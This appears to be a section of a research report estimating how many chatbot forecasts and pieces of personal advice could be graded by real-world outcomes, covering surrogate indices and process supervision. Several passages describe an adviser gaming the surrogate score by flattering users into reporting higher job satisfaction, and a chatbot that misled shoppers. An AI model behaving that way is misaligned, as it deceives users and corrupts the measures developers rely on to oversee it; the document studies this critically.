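Each percentage in the next table is the share of requests that pass a test, out of those that passed the tests above it. The low and high values give a range that seems plausible, though values outside it are possible.

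| Test | Forecasts, low to high | Basis | Advice, low to high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise question | 30–70% | Both assumed | 30–60% | Both assumed |
| Condition occurs | 70–90% | Both assumed | 62–76% | Both measured |
| Wait under six months | 40–80% | Both assumed | 30–60% | Both assumed |
| Outcome on record | 64–96% | Both measured | 1–43% | Low assumed, high measured |
| One outcome informative | 100% | Assumed | 10–30% | Both assumed |
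| Agreed standard | 100% | Assumed | 50–80% | Both assumed |
| **Requests that pass all six** | **11–97 of 200** | | **0–23 of 800** | |

The measured values come from the case sections, and none comes from a sample like this one. For forecasts, *FutureWorld* had an answer for 64% of its questions at the first check, and about 96% of the FutureSearch questions didn't need annulling. Both sets contained only screened questions, so ordinary requests might resolve less often.

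For advice, the condition is that the person follows it, and the values are the rates at which people in the British chatbot trial reported doing so, 62% for very severe problems and 76% for personal advice in general. The 43% for recorded outcomes is the share of Levitt's coin-toss participants who returned the six-month survey when it was due. They had signed up for a study, so a company that emailed ordinary users would probably get fewer replies. The low value of 1% is for a company that follows up only a small sample.

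Most of the assumed values are judgements about what people tend to ask. Waiting times, for example, depend heavily on the subject. Only 22% of the questions in the existential risk tournament had resolved after three years, because its organisers were interested in the distant future. People who ask about the weather or next week's football would have nearly all their answers within days.

Every forecast passes the fifth test because training on single outcomes has worked when there were thousands of them. But advice passes only if the outcome shows that the advice made the difference, which is true of a tap that stops leaking but not of a mood that improves after three weeks.

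The high value for forecasts is

200 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 97

and for advice it is

800 × 0.6 × 0.76 × 0.6 × 0.43 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 23

Altogether, outcomes could grade between 11 and 119 of the 1,000 answers, or about 1% to 12%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because that would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the high total of 119 and changes one thing at a time.

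| Change | Answers that outcomes could grade |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| 50 forecasts and 950 requests for advice | 51 |
| Low values for precision | 53 |
| Low values for the wait | 60 |
| Low values for recording | 65 |
| Low values for conditions | 94 |
| Low value for informative outcomes | 104 |
| Low value for agreed standards | 111 |

The total depends most on the mix of requests. With 500 forecasts instead of 200, it would rise to 256. A company could therefore train on outcomes for much of its work if it sells forecasts to investors, but not if its users mostly want personal advice.

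Precision comes next, and developers have some control over it because a model can rewrite a vague question. But counting every rewritten question as a success would overstate the reach of outcome rewards, because some, like the one about measles, no longer address the person's worry.

For advice alone, the number of gradable answers depends most on how often companies learn the outcome. If they learned it in only 1% of cases, the number would fall from 23 to less than one. If they learned every outcome, it would rise to about 53. Even then, companies could grade fewer than 7% of the 800 answers by outcome, because the answers must still pass the other tests.

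### Counting important questions for more

A count treats a question about a dripping tap and a question about a custody dispute as equal. According to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), Anthropic rated 94% of legal questions as high-stakes or higher, along with 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about money. Combining the last two with the shares of guidance in each area gives

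0.27 × 0.81 + 0.11 × 0.80 ≈ 31%

so health and money alone make nearly a third of personal guidance high-stakes.

Suppose half of the 800 requests for advice and a quarter of the 200 forecasts are important, and an important request counts ten times as much as an ordinary one. The total weight is then 450 × 10 + 550 = 5,050. If important requests pass the tests as often as ordinary ones of the same type, about 35 of the 119 gradable answers are important, and the reach falls from 12% to about 9%. It falls because a larger share of the advice than of the forecasts is important, and little advice can be graded by its outcome.

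Important requests may also pass less often, since they tend to involve long waits and choices that people make only once. If just 13 of the 119 were important, the weighted reach would be

(13 × 10 + 106) / 5,050 ≈ 5%

Medicine could be an exception. Hospitals and death registers record many of the outcomes that matter most, such as whether a patient survived a year after a hip replacement. About 54 of the 119 gradable answers would have to be important to keep the weighted reach at 12%. That might be realistic for a medical adviser with access to patients' records, but a general chatbot doesn't have that access.

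### Grading versions of an adviser

Comparing two versions of an adviser covers more requests than grading each answer. The developer gives everyone the same questionnaire, so people's own questions don't need to be precise. People who ignore the advice still count in the average, and the developer needs replies only from a random sample. Only two of the six tests still apply, the wait and the agreed standard. Using the same percentages, between 15% (0.3 × 0.5) and 48% (0.6 × 0.8) of the 800 requests for advice would pass both, or 120 to 384 requests.

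With the forecasts added, outcomes would have some bearing on 131 to 481 of the 1,000 requests. But a model learns much less from a single average score than from a score for each answer, and versions may differ by as little as 0.05 standard deviations, the difference that personal details made in the British trial.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

The wait still excludes at least 40% of the advice. A developer could shorten the wait by combining several substitute measures to predict the late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this and when it works.

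The method combines an experiment that has recorded only early results with older records on other people. The older records include the same early measures and the late outcome, but not who received the treatment. Researchers use these records to find a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

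Suppose older records show that satisfaction with life after five years rises by 0.3 for each extra point of sleep quality at three months, and by 0.5 for each extra point of job satisfaction. A new version of an adviser raises sleep quality by 0.2 points and job satisfaction by 0.4. Its predicted effect after five years is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.26 points

and the developer has the figure after three months.

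The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same recorded traits, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Once researchers know someone's sleep and job satisfaction, knowing which adviser the person had shouldn't improve the prediction.
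- *Comparability* means that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older records.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, organisers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from Riverside's early data, using a formula based on data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

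| Early data used | Average effect on employment so far | Predicted nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the index was close to the true 6.4 points, seven and a half years before the final data. It also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, against an actual $249. The average effect over those 18 months was nearly twice the true figure, because Riverside had encouraged people to take any job they could find. Employment jumped as a result, and the gain later shrank. The index predicted better because it used records of how early work, earnings and welfare payments relate to employment over nine years.

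The result is encouraging but depends on the assumptions. With 18 months of data, Athey and colleagues found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability failed their test because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same traits and early records. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

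They also knew that 18 months of data was enough only because they already had the nine-year results. A year of data would have given a prediction of 4.7 points. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers know which early measures to use and how long to track them. Almost no such studies exist for personal advice from chatbots, whereas job training has decades of them.

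### When the adviser learns to move the early measures

Surrogacy is the assumption most at risk if a developer uses the index as a training reward. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. When advertisements are informative, people who click are often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so it scores well without producing sales. They note that schools have the same problem when they teach to the test.

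In the example above, an adviser could raise people's *reported* job satisfaction by 0.4 points just by persuading them to see the same job more favourably for a few weeks. The index would still credit the adviser with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of satisfaction five years later. We can't use the older records to predict the result here, because the people in them were usually more satisfied for reasons that lasted.

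Riverside's programme was fixed before anyone built the index, so nobody had adjusted the programme to score well on it. Training, however, adjusts a model over thousands of steps towards whatever raises the score. Adding measures that are harder to influence, such as payslips or a friend's report, would help, just as adding time spent on the website helps to expose clickbait. A developer could also follow a random sample of users for five years and correct the formula when its predictions fail, but the corrections would arrive years after the model had learned to exploit the formula.

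If an index worked for advice, it would remove the six-month limit, and comparisons between versions could cover 50–80% of the 800 requests instead of 15–48%. It wouldn't help with a question about which countries will have nuclear weapons in 25 years, because the method predicts a treatment's average effect on many people, not whether a particular event will happen.

### Whether to supervise the reasoning instead

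Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organisation Ought, argue that developers should mostly stop relying on outcomes to train AI for forecasts over decades, policy, personal planning and AI alignment research. Gathering outcome data for such work, they say, is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". AI trained only on outcomes would therefore improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, and more slowly at the decisions that matter most.

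Stuhlmüller and Byun propose supervising the process instead, by breaking a long task into short steps that a person can judge. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, and then check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people. A supervisor can correct each step without waiting to see whether the person's health improves. As an example of trust without past results, Stuhlmüller and Byun cite the engineers who expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

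They also worry about systems that learn to game outcome measures, as the flattering adviser does. People would have a better chance of noticing this if they could understand the system's steps.

The opposing argument is that real events supply almost unlimited questions, and that skill learned from them will carry over to questions that don't resolve. The forecasting experiments give this some support, because skill often carried over to new kinds of short-range question. A model that has learned to weigh evidence and avoid overconfidence could plausibly do the same in a 25-year forecast. Even Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that outcome training has usually worked better in machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole did much better than the more structured ones they replaced.

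Supervising the process also has a gap, because someone has to know which steps are good. Doctors trust randomised trials partly because other methods have led to treatments that later failed, and the telescope's engineers relied on physics and components that people had tested many times. No such track record exists for a question such as how a new technology will change politics over 30 years. A supervisor could reward reasoning that looks careful but is wrong, much as the shoppers in the hindsight experiment at first gave good ratings to a chatbot that had misled them.

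The two approaches can also be combined. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a business advice system that proposes actions a careful person would approve of beforehand, then uses a model trained on past results to choose among those that look equally good. The shop manager could use reasoning to rule out a price cut that would bankrupt the shop, and sales data to choose between cuts of 5% and 10%.

In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on the outcomes of questions that resolve within three months, a second on people's judgements of its reasoning, and a third on both. All three would then forecast events one, two and five years ahead. If the first copy's lead over the second stayed about the same at every horizon, skill learned from short-range outcomes would seem to carry over to longer-range forecasts. If the lead disappeared or reversed by the second year, the case for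 supervising reasoning would be much stronger. The researchers would need hundreds of largely independent questions at each horizon, and a fourth copy given neither kind of training to show whether either method had helped.

Researchers could run the two-year part now, using a model whose training text ends in late 2024, if they could keep later news out of its searches. The five-year part would take until 2031 with a current model. Testing advice would require a separate trial that randomly assigned people to different advisers, because a model could become a better forecaster without learning which of two lives someone would prefer.
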